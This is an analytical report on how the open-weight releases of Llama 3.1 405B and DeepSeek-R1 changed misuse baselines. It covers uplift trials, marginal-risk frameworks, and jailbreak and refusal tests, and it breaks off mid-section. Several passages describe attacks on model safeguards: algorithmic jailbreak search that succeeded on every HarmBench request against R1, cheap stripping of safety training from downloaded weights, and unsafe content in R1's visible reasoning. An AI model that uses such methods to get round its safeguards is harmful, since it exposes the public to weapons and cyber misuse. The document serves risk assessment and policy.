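# How Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 changed the baseline for judging misuse of open-weight AI models

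## Open weights, uplift and what a misuse baseline is

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot watch for abuse, block users or withdraw the copies people have downloaded, as it could if it offered the model only through its own website or programming interface. Governments and researchers therefore try to judge before a release whether the model would help people do serious harm, especially with biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

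Assessors measure a new model's added risk against a misuse baseline, the level of harmful capability they treat as already available. For example, a chatbot that recites facts about a dangerous pathogen adds little if an encyclopedia prints the same facts. In July 2024 the American company Meta defended its release of Llama 3.1 405B by comparing the model with internet search. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, developers increasingly compared their new models with open-weight models that people could already download.

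### The two releases

Meta published Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. Meta's launch post, *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), called it the largest and most capable openly available model in the world, and the first to rival the best closed ones. Benchmark scores mostly support this. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reported that it scored 73.3% on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test across academic subjects, against 74.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 77.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B, the nearest open-weight model in size, scored 62.7%. These are Meta's own figures, but *Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's AI strategy*, in the newsletter Interconnects, also described this as the first open launch at which a comparison with closed frontier models looked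 fair.

People who download Llama 3.1 405B avoid the expense of training it, which took more than 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but they still need powerful hardware to run it. At 16-bit precision, the weights take up about 810 gigabytes, more than the eight 80-gigabyte chips in a standard AI server can hold, so the Llama Team ran the model on 16 H100s in two machines. Meta also released an 8-bit version that fits on one server, but acknowledged that the average developer would find a model of this size challenging to use.

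Meta also attached conditions to the model's use. The licence, posted with the weights on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. An acceptable use policy barred everyone from using the model for weapons development, malware, fraud and many other purposes. Downloaders also had to share their contact details.

DeepSeek posted R1 on Hugging Face on 20 January 2025 under the MIT License, a permissive licence with no limit on company size and no list of forbidden uses. DeepSeek trained R1 to write out long working before it answers, largely by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and coding problems. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, built this reasoning model on an earlier DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. (Some listings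 give 685 billion, a difference SemiAnalysis traces to an extra prediction module of 14 billion.) All the parameters must still be held in memory. At 8 bits each they take up about 671 gigabytes, slightly too much for a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. This is consistent with the estimate of around a dozen such chips that BGR, in *DeepSeek R1 AI Can Now Run On A Single GPU*, relayed from TechCrunch. The full R1 therefore needed more memory than the 8-bit Llama. It does about an eleventh of the arithmetic per token, but writes far more tokens to reach an answer.

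People without a dozen such chips could use R1 through DeepSeek's own service, at $2.19 per million output tokens, or run one of the six smaller "distilled" models that DeepSeek released alongside it. These have between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made them by training open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3, on text that R1 had generated.

At launch, DeepSeek said R1 performed on a par with OpenAI's o1, a closed reasoning model. Guo and colleagues reported that R1 scored 84.0% on MMLU-Pro, nearly 11 points above Meta's figure for Llama 3.1 405B, although two developers testing their own models rarely use identical set-ups. DeepSeek released an update, R1-0528, on 28 May 2025 under the same licence. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported DeepSeek's figures showing that accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 79.8% to 91.4%,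 and that the share of real software problems solved on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49.2% to 57.6%. NVIDIA reports a rise from 70% to 87.5% on the 2025 AIME. Jiang reported in *China's DeepSeek closes in on US rival OpenAI* that, by DeepSeek's account, the update outperformed Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 and matched models from OpenAI and Google. In ten months, the open-weight frontier, meaning the most capable open-weight models available at a given date, had moved from a model close to GPT-4o to one that its developer ranked with the best closed reasoning models.

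### Uplift and the control condition

Benchmarks of this kind measure general ability. For misuse, the quantity of interest is uplift, the increase in a person's success at a harmful task when that person has the model:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate under the control condition

The control condition is whatever the comparison group may use. *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) describes Meta's trials on chemical and biological weapons, in which the comparison group had internet access. A trial could equally give that group both internet access and an existing open-weight model.

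Suppose that 10% of people succeed at some harmful task with internet search alone, 16% with an open-weight model that is already out, and 18% with a new model. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to real ones.

| What people may use | Success rate | Uplift over internet search | Uplift over the existing open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search only | 10% | – | – |
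| Existing open-weight model | 16% | 6 points | – |
| New model | 18% | 8 points | 2 points |

The new model's uplift is 8 points over internet search but 2 points over the existing model, because earlier releases had already added 6. The 2-point figure measures what this release changes, while the 8-point figure measures the total change from a world with search engines and no such models. The later dispute over rising baselines centers on the fact that a long run of releases can each add 2 points while the total uplift over internet search keeps growing.

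The sum works only because all three groups attempt the same task, with similar skill and the same amount of time. A 6-point gain in one laboratory's trial and a 2-point gain in another's can't be added to get 8. Using 16% as the baseline also assumes that people who intend harm would find the existing model, get it running and know how to use it. If most of them would not, internet search remains the more realistic control, no matter how many capable models are available on Hugging Face.

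The 2-point gap is also harder to detect. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial needs about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, and about 5,500 in each group for the 2-point gap. A trial with a few hundred participants and an existing open model as its control would therefore probably find no significant uplift, even if the 2-point gap were real.

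### Marginal risk

Uplift describes what one person can do with one model. The wider notion is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond the chosen baseline. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave it the form that most later discussion uses. They defined it as the extent to which open models increase the societal risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or pre-existing technologies such as web search, and they adapted a method from computer security to assess it in six steps:

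1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk on top of this.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

An uplift trial provides evidence for the fourth step but little for the others. An eight-point uplift in writing fraudulent emails may do little damage if filters catch the emails anyway, while a two-point uplift on a weapons task could matter a great deal.

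Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low at the time for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models had made such images easy for non-experts to produce, victims had already suffered, and defending against them looked hard. They also scored seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. They wrote that those six were insufficient on their own to show that open models had raised the risk, though this did not make them wrong.

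Assessors using the framework choose their own baseline. Kapoor and colleagues list the status quo, closed models, older technologies and hypothetical alternatives as possible reference points. They also say the framework cannot settle whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh benefits against risks and does not cover dangers nobody has thought of yet. One of the 25 authors worked at Meta, which had an obvious interest in the result of the comparison, though the others came mostly from universities and non-profit groups.

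The US government took up the idea the same year. An executive order had asked for a report on powerful models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, issued the report on 30 July 2024, a week after Llama 3.1 405B came out. Most of those who sent the agency comments favoured a marginal-risk analysis. In its comment, Meta proposed comparing open models with both pre-existing technologies and closed models.

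NTIA added a third. The *Background* chapter of its report counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. The risk must be greater for open-weight models than for closed ones. It must be greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models too small for the executive order's definition, such as those under 10 billion parameters. And it must come from future models, on top of the risk from models whose weights are already public. The last condition is there because nobody can recall weights once they are released, so a restriction works best on models that are not yet out.

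The idea of comparing new models with earlier open-weight models therefore predates R1, which gave assessors a much stronger model for comparison. NTIA also saw that the condition might tempt a developer to release another unsafe model, and warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make doing so wise.

NTIA applied the test in its *Public Safety* chapter and found that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons tasks relative to open sources on the internet. It added that future models might, particularly if they improved significantly at multi-step reasoning. R1, which was trained for multi-step reasoning, arrived less than six months later. NTIA called the marginal risk for cyberattacks unclear and thought it would vary with the type of attack and the attacker's skill. It thought near-term gains for attackers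 were most likely in phishing and other deception.

In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA (2024) weighed restricting open weights, monitoring their risks and actively promoting openness. It advised against restrictions for the time being and called for the government to monitor the risks instead. It also recognised that its own test is hard to apply before a release, because researchers mostly study models that are already public. Their work can establish the baseline but cannot measure what a future release will add, so the evidence that would justify holding a model back might appear only after its release.

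### How a release moves the baseline

A new open-weight model can raise the baseline for the next one by being more capable, having weaker safeguards, or being cheaper and easier to obtain. R1 plausibly did all three to some degree, but each needs its own evidence, because evidence for one is a poor guide to the others.

The worked example illustrates greater capability, since the new model raises the success rate from 16% to 18% and so becomes the comparator for later models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that if someone gets past R1's safeguards, its stronger reasoning makes a harmful plan more workable. Capability tests and worst-case fine-tuning both provide direct evidence of such capability. In worst-case fine-tuning, testers train a model further to find the most dangerous ability an adversary could draw from it.

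Weaker safeguards can raise the baseline without any gain in skill. If the existing model in the example refused every harmful request and its users could not get round the refusals, their success rate would fall back from 16% to 10%. A new model that answers would then show 8 points of uplift, even if the two models knew the same things. Guo and colleagues rate R1's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and as much better when R1 runs with a separate risk-control system. The Llama Team found that adding Llama Guard 3, a filter model released alongside Llama 3.1, cut violations of its safety rules by 65% on average. People who run downloaded weights can leave such filters off.

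People who download the weights can also remove the built-in refusals. NTIA cites an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B, an earlier and much smaller Meta model, for under $200 while keeping its performance. A model's refusals therefore barely affect the baseline for a determined person with some technical skill. They matter more for someone who types a request and gives up when the model refuses. Refusal tests, which count how often a model declines harmful requests, show what this less persistent user would encounter.

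Lower cost and easier access change who can reach a given capability. The full R1 did not lower the hardware requirements, since it needed more memory than the 8-bit Llama, but its smaller versions did. When DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, it also released a distilled model with 8 billion parameters that runs on a single chip. This model is less capable than the full R1, but far more people can run it. It falls below NTIA's line of 10 billion parameters, so by the agency's test it belongs to the background against which larger models are judged. Neither a refusal rate nor a capability score for the full R1 measures this change in access, though records of what people have done with downloaded models come closer.

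## Human trials against internet search: Meta's case for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta defended the release of Llama 3.1 405B with an argument about search engines and two trials with human participants. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the argument in an open letter on release day, 23 July 2024. He thought open models should be safer from unintended harm because more people can inspect them. On deliberate misuse, he pointed out that models learn from material already on the internet. His starting point, in the passage that Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* quoted, was whether a model lets people do harm that they could not do with the results of a quick web search.

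A model trained on the internet may still save someone weeks of searching or catch an error in their plan, even if every fact it gives is online somewhere. Uplift trials test whether it does. Platformer found Zuckerberg's argument sound for the models available then, which it thought did little more than repeat their training data, but less clearly so for future models that could reason and carry out complex plans.

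In its safety post the same day, Meta reported that it had tested the model for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, and had not detected a "meaningful uplift" in either. The post does not define how large an uplift must be to count as meaningful.

### The chemical and biological planning exercise

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a weapons study in which Meta's researchers gave two-person teams six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack, from acquiring the agent to delivering it. Some teams had no formal training, while in others both members had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The control teams could use the internet. The other teams could also use a Llama 3 model that could search the web, run code and consult hundreds of preloaded scientific papers. These tools made the test more demanding than one with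 a plain chatbot, which was appropriate because anyone who downloads the model can add similar tools.

Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored each plan at four stages of the attack, for qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and probability of success. To even out differences between graders, they used a Delphi process, in which experts revise their judgments over several rounds after seeing each other's. The researchers combined the stage scores into one total.

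Teams with Llama did not score significantly higher than the control teams. This was true when the researchers pooled all the Llama teams and when they analysed the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models, or the chemical and biological scenarios, separately. After checking the results with weapons experts, Meta's researchers concluded that there was a low risk that releasing the models would make such attacks more likely.

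The design is reasonable, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports the results in very little detail. It omits the number of teams, the average scores, the difference between the groups and the confidence interval for that difference. A reader can't tell whether the Llama teams did slightly worse than the control teams, about the same, or much better but with too few teams for the difference to be statistically significant.

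Meta's researchers describe their sample as sufficient based on a preliminary study with a power analysis, which calculates the sample size a trial needs. They don't give the effect size they used, so readers can't tell how small a difference the trial could reliably detect. The required sample size depends heavily on that choice. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, about 16 teams per group are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Detecting a difference half that size takes about 63 teams per group, or some 250 people in all, each working for six hours.

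The separate analyses are even harder to judge. The pooled comparison includes teams that used the weaker 70-billion-parameter model, which could dilute any effect of the 405-billion one. Analyzing the larger model alone avoids this but leaves fewer teams. Meta's researchers also don't report whether they blocked the control teams from using other chatbots. If some control teams used ChatGPT, the trial would have compared Llama with a rival model instead of with search.

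Such gaps are common in this field. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found the methods and results of most developers' biological risk evaluations very opaque, and suggested that developers may be withholding details to avoid spreading hazardous information. That would be a good reason to withhold the plans, but publishing the number of teams or the average score probably wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

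### The hacking exercise

Meta published much more about its cyber trial. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Meta's security researchers, reports that 141 employees volunteered and 62 completed the study. Half were experts in offensive security, the work of breaking into systems to find their weaknesses. The other 31 counted as novices because they lacked security expertise, but they were still technical people, since every participant had to be familiar with a Linux terminal.

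Each volunteer attacked two practice machines on Hack The Box, a site that hosts hacking exercises. They had an hour for the first machine, with a search engine but no language model. After a break of five to ten minutes, they had another hour for the second, with a search engine and Llama 3.1 405B in a chat window. Wan and colleagues divided each attack into four phases, from scanning the machine to taking full control of it, and counted the phases each person completed.

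| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Phases completed with the model, compared with search alone | 39 against 32 (22% more) | 6% fewer |
| Average time per phase with the model | 9 min 12 s shorter | 1 min 44 s shorter |
| p-value for the difference in phase completion | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The time savings come only from people who reached the same phase in both hours. None of the novices took full control of a machine in either hour.

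The 31 novices could have completed at most 124 phases in an hour, four each. They went from 26% of the possible phases to 31% with the model, an uplift of between 5 and 6 percentage points. The p-value of 0.34 means that if the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. The gap is therefore weak evidence either way on whether the model helped. A rough calculation that treats every completed phase as an independent event gives a 95% interval from about 24% fewer phases with the model to about 95% more. The exact interval would differ, because each phase depends on the one before and the same people took part in both hours, but the data clearly fit both a reduction in completed phases and a large increase.

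In a survey of the volunteers, 22 of the 31 novices thought they had learned faster with the model, and the same number reported less mental effort. Experts were less impressed, and one was pleased that the AI was "as bad as I am" at these exercises. The survey answers were a poor guide to results, as their correlations with the time volunteers saved were all below 0.2.

The main weakness in the design is that everyone used the model in the second hour, so any effect of going second is mixed in with the effect of the model. Wan and colleagues point out that volunteers may have applied techniques they had just learned in the first hour and were already warmed up. This would make the model look more useful than it was. Other effects would make it look less useful. Some people may have felt rushed when a session ran into their next meeting, and one volunteer waited for the model to finish long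 answers so that observers would have the complete output. The data aren't enough to tell which of these effects was larger.

The two hours also involved different machines, and one may have been easier than the other. Wan and colleagues randomly assigned half of each group to start on each machine, so differences in difficulty should roughly cancel out across the group, though they still add noise. They could also have randomly assigned half the volunteers to use the model first, but some of those people might then have applied what they had learned from the model in the hour without it. Separate groups, as in the weapons study, avoid this problem but need more people.

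Wan and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations. They write that the study could detect only large effects, because success rates varied so much between volunteers and there were so many possible confounds, and that the sample was smaller than they wanted. They also note that both machines were among the easiest on the site, that all the volunteers worked for Meta, and that results on harder targets might differ. In their appendix, they conclude that nobody can soundly attribute the novices' gain to the model, to chance or to bias.

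The main text of the same paper makes a stronger claim, that the uplift for both groups was "negligible". The study does not support that word, because the 22% gain for novices may be due to chance but is not negligible if it is real. Meta's public statement that it had "not detected" a meaningful uplift is closer to what the study found, but readers can interpret it correctly only if they know how small an uplift the study could have detected.

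### Other open models as a baseline

Besides search, Meta's baselines in July 2024 included models that people could already use. Wan and colleagues compared Llama with these models on phishing. Two of them were open-weight: Qwen 2 72B, from Alibaba, and Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral. Each model tried to deceive a simulated victim, played by another language model, in 250 test cases. A judge model then scored the attempts, with higher scores for more effective deception.

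| Model | Weights | Average score from the judge model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Closed | 3.98 |
| Qwen 2 72B | Open | 3.52 |
| Llama 3 70B | Open | 2.95 |
| Llama 3 405B | Open | 2.60 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Open | 1.68 |

Wan and colleagues concluded that the Llama models were unlikely to pose a greater risk to third parties than alternatives already available. They made this argument about marginal risk, with an open-weight model as a comparator, six months before DeepSeek-R1. Their comparison was fairly cautious in one respect, because they tested "helpful-only" versions of Llama, without the usual safety training, so that refusals would not hide its ability. Any refusals by the other models would have lowered those models' scores, and Qwen 2 still scored higher than Llama.

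The simulation is a weaker guide to how well any of these models would deceive real people. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Llama 3 70B both played the victim and judged the attempts by the two Llama models. It rated 24% of its own phishing attempts as successful but only 14% of the 405B model's, an odd result given that the 70B model is smaller. Four human graders who checked a sample of ten test cases also scored the 405B model below GPT-4 Turbo, but by a much smaller margin, 2.62 against 2.90. No people were tested writing phishing messages with and without the model, so the comparison with other models does not measure uplift over search.

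The choice of baseline matters more in another test in the same paper, in which models tried to exploit flaws in small programs. Llama 3 405B came first with a score of 0.49, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo at 0.40 and Mixtral at 0.35. It did add capability compared with existing open-weight models, the baseline used in the phishing test. Wan and colleagues instead compared it with conventional security tools, and argued that no language model had outperformed those tools on real programs. Both comparisons are legitimate, but Meta emphasised search engines as the baseline for the human trials, rival models for phishing and conventional tools for exploiting software, and Llama did not clearly beat any of them. A developer that named its baseline for each kind of attack before testing would avoid the suspicion that it had picked the most favourable one afterwards.

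Meta also let the model attack a Windows machine without human help. In 23 runs, the 405B model found open services on the network but never managed to exploit one. Wan and colleagues did not fine-tune it for the task or give it more elaborate agent software, and they warned that a skilled attacker who did so might get further.

### Whether Meta removed the safeguards

Three days after the release, the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for mandatory safety standards in the US, criticised Meta's testing in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024). As far as the group could tell from the technical report, Meta had run its catastrophic-risk tests only on the version of the model with safety training. Since people can cheaply strip that training from downloaded weights, as researchers had done with Llama 2, the group argued that Meta had "essentially run a closed-source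 safety test on an open-source AI system".

The principle is right because, if the model in an uplift trial refuses to help, the result reflects its refusals as well as its skill. A low score is then weak evidence that a version that never refuses would be safe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the same objection in *Llama Llama-3-405B?* and argued that testers should also have the chance to fine-tune the model and build tools around it, because Meta was irreversibly releasing everything that people could later make from the weights.

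The criticism is at least partly wrong about what Meta did, because both tests used models that lacked at least some of their protections. Wan and colleagues used helpful-only models in the phishing test and gave the 62 volunteers in the hacking trial an "unmoderated" version of Llama 3.1 405B. They don't define "unmoderated", which may mean that the model had no safety training or only that it had no separate filter such as Llama Guard.

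*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not state, however, whether the teams in the chemical and biological study used a model with its safety training removed, or how often the model refused to help them. Chemical and biological misuse is the most serious of the possible harms and the one for which refusals would matter most. If Meta did use an unrestricted model, saying so would have answered the objection.

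Meta's public reply covered only cybersecurity. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade, a research group, had written that his group could strip the safety training from Llama 3 70B in minutes for $0.50. Joshua Saxe, who co-wrote the cybersecurity paper, answered that Meta had shown its work by publishing its security tests and a white paper. That is a fair reply about hacking, but it doesn't address weapons.

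Mowshowitz was nevertheless more than 99% confident that the release was safe. He based this on experience with other models of about GPT-4's ability, which had not proved catastrophic, rather than on Meta's trials. He doubted the trials would have caught a danger if there had been one. So one of Meta's critics accepted its conclusion, but by comparing Llama 3.1 405B with existing models instead of with internet search.

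### Why a non-significant result is not proof of no effect

Meta described its weapons study as consistent with research on other high-performing models. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviews that research and lists four earlier studies of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. Meta's study is not on the list, but it can be compared with three of the four because they used the same control condition.

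| Study | Participants | Control condition | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | 9–12 | None | Potential for uplift |
| RAND, 2024 | 45 | Internet | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI (GPT-4), 2024 | 100 | Internet | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic (Claude 3), 2024 | Not given | Internet | Minor uplift, significance unclear |
| Meta (Llama 3), 2024 | Not given | Internet | No significant uplift |

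The studies with an internet control look consistent. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of someone planning and carrying out a biological attack, compared with internet access. They also stressed that information is only an early step. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, and a six-hour planning exercise tests none of these. This limits what either a positive or a negative result would mean, since a better plan on paper may still fail in the laboratory.

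However, Peppin and colleagues' evidence is thinner than this conclusion suggests. They describe the field as young and its methods as limited, and one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of the four studies. In the heading of their table, they describe every study with an internet control as finding a non-significant increase, but in the table they list the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. Several of them worked at Cohere or Mistral, which develop language models. In the conclusion to the 2024 preprint, they warned that it would be irresponsible to read their findings as dismissing the risk.

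Several small trials that each find no significant effect don't prove that there is none. If their gains tend to point the same way, a pooled analysis might detect an effect that the separate trials missed. OpenAI published figures that can be pooled. With GPT-4, experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. Meta published no such figure for its weapons study, so a pooled analysis can't include it.

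To show that a model gives no meaningful uplift, researchers would have to decide beforehand how much uplift would be meaningful, then run a trial large enough for the whole interval around the result to fall below that limit. If the limit were 5 percentage points, a measured uplift of 1 point with an interval from −2 to 4 would support the claim. An interval from −15 to 17 around the same result would give it almost no support, although both results are "not significant". Neither of Meta's papers sets such a limit. Even a small increase in the chance of success may matter for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, so the limit would have to be low and the trial correspondingly large.

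Later trials reported their results more fully. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) followed 153 novices through eight weeks of laboratory work. The control group had ordinary online resources, and the researchers blocked language models on its devices and network. The other group also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. The estimated improvement with the models was 1.42-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This result was also not statistically significant, but the interval lets readers see that the effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), reported having too few participants to establish statistical significance.

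On tasks done at a computer, language models have since shown a clear advantage over internet search alone. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Participants worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. On three of the four sets with an expert comparison, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. These results concern newer models and different tasks, so they don't overturn Meta's finding about Llama 3.1 405B, but a developer can no longer cite the 2024 trials as evidence that language models in general add little to search. Because the control groups in both 2026 trials had no language model, neither trial shows how much a new model would add for someone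 who already has an open-weight one.

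## Refusal tests of DeepSeek-R1 in 2025

Eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, two security companies published tests of its safeguards. University researchers, a Chinese telecoms company and the US government followed. They all sent R1 harmful requests and counted how many it answered, rather than asking people to attempt a harmful task with the model, as Meta had done with Llama. A plain refusal test uses requests as anyone might type them. In a harder version, the tester adds a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. The tester then reports the attack success rate, which is the share of these harmful requests that the model answers.

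### Tests with jailbreaks

Cisco, which sells networking and security products, ran the best-known of these tests with the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. For each request, an algorithm searched for a jailbreak that would make R1 comply, and it found one for all 50. The assessment cost less than $50.

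| Model | Weights | Attack success rate in Cisco's test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 96% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 36% |
| o1-preview | Closed | 26% |

Cisco published the other models' scores in a chart, and the press reported them with varying care. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, gave the figure for o1-preview, and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gave the one for Claude. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* gives 96% for Llama 3.1 405B but attributes the 86% to "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that does not exist. A reader's comment under Cisco's post gives ChatGPT's score as 86%, so the figure very probably belongs to GPT-4o. Cisco also tested Google's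 Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored between 36% and 96%, judging by SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*.

Llama 3.1 405B refused two of the 50 requests. If the two models were equally easy to jailbreak, chance would produce a gap of that size about half the time. Cisco's test therefore doesn't show a difference between R1 and Llama, which Meta had released six months earlier, but it clearly shows that both were easier to jailbreak than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview.

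Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and self-evaluation, may have compromised R1's safeguards. Cisco's own scores give little support to this. Llama 3.1 405B did almost as badly as R1, although its training run was expensive and included no comparable reasoning training. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, scored best. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek put less work into safety. Cisco also had a commercial interest in the result, since it sells a product called AI Defense and its post advised companies to buy third-party guardrails.

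Enkrypt AI (2025), a Boston company that sells AI security and compliance software, announced on the same day that R1 was 11 times as likely as OpenAI's o1 to produce harmful output. In the company's *Red Teaming Report* (2025), R1 produced harmful content, such as hate speech or criminal plans, in 45% of attacks. If the company's multiples are right, o1 did so in about 4% and GPT-4o in 18%. For malicious or insecure code, R1's rate was 78%, which would put GPT-4o at about 62%, so the announcement used the category and competitor that made R1 look worst. Enkrypt AI doesn't say how many prompts it used, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. It recommended guardrails and continuous monitoring, and it sells products of that kind.

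On 30 September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a test comparing R1, R1-0528 and the later DeepSeek V3.1 with four American models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US reference models. CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

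NIST's release does not give the number of requests or a separate score for each American model. The separate scores matter because OpenAI's gpt-oss is open-weight. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports a range of 5% to 12% for the American models. If that range includes gpt-oss, an open-weight model can resist a common jailbreak as long as nobody alters it.

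The evaluation was also political. The administration's AI plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and in the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that American AI dominates. That is no reason to dismiss the 94%, but the figure is of limited use here because CAISI did not test any open-weight model from before R1, such as Llama 3.1 405B. The 86-point gap therefore shows how far R1-0528 lagged behind newer American models in resisting jailbreaks, not what R1 added to the open-weight models of January 2025.

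Another test of the same model produced a much lower figure. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) gives R1-0528 a score of 39.6% on 96 jailbreak prompts, and 30.0% on 120 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Part of the difference may come from how testers count success. Cisco counted a request as a success if its algorithm found any jailbreak that worked, while FlagEval used a fixed set of prompts and StrongREJECT, a scoring method that gives less credit to vague answers. Because an attack success rate depends on the attack and the scoring as well as the model, comparing models within one test is more useful than comparing scores from different tests, which is mostly pointless.

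### Plain requests and service filters

DeepSeek published its own safety results in a long appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper that also appeared in *Nature*. Some of the results date from April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released the model for download.

The appendix reports R1's results with and without the filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service. The filter first checks a user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier model, which reviews the answer against written safety rules. The service can then retract the answer.

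DeepSeek's researchers used HarmBench and a set of 1,120 questions they wrote themselves, with 20 in Chinese and 20 in English on each of 28 subjects. GPT-4o judged the answers. The HarmBench column in the table below is 100 minus the safety score DeepSeek reported.

| Model | Unsafe on HarmBench | Unsafe on DeepSeek's own questions |
|---|---|---|
| R1 without the filter | 65.0% | 25.2% |
| R1 with the filter | 10.7% | 8.5% |
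| DeepSeek-V3 without the filter | 33.0% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (open-weight) | 17.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 27.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.7% | 10.7% |
| o1 | 16.0% | 9.0% |

The first row is the relevant one for open-weight misuse, because the filter does not come with the weights. The second row shows what users of DeepSeek's service would have encountered. It is the fairer comparison with the closed models, whose scores include any filters their developers run. With the filter, R1 looked about as safe as o1, but its refusal rate on DeepSeek's own questions rose from 5.6% to 27.3%.

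DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench score mainly to copyright, since R1 would reproduce song lyrics when asked. That is a fair point about HarmBench, because reproducing lyrics doesn't help anyone build a weapon. But DeepSeek also claims that R1 handles questions about illegal and criminal behaviour exceptionally well, and its figures support this only with the filter on. Without the filter, 28.9% of R1's answers in that category were unsafe, the highest rate of any model in DeepSeek's comparison. The rate was 17.3% for V3 and 14.5% for Qwen2.5.

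R1's visible reasoning accounts for some of its unsafe output. When DeepSeek hid the reasoning that R1 writes before its answer, the share of unsafe responses on HarmBench fell from 65% to 42%. A person running the downloaded model can read that reasoning, so they may see unsafe content even if R1 ends with a refusal.

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a larger set of tests, which compared R1 with V3, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's closed o3-mini. The team was led from the University of California, Santa Cruz. Some members worked at Cisco Research, and Cisco paid for part of the project. GPT-4o again judged the answers. The table gives the share of answers judged unsafe, with the number of prompts in brackets.

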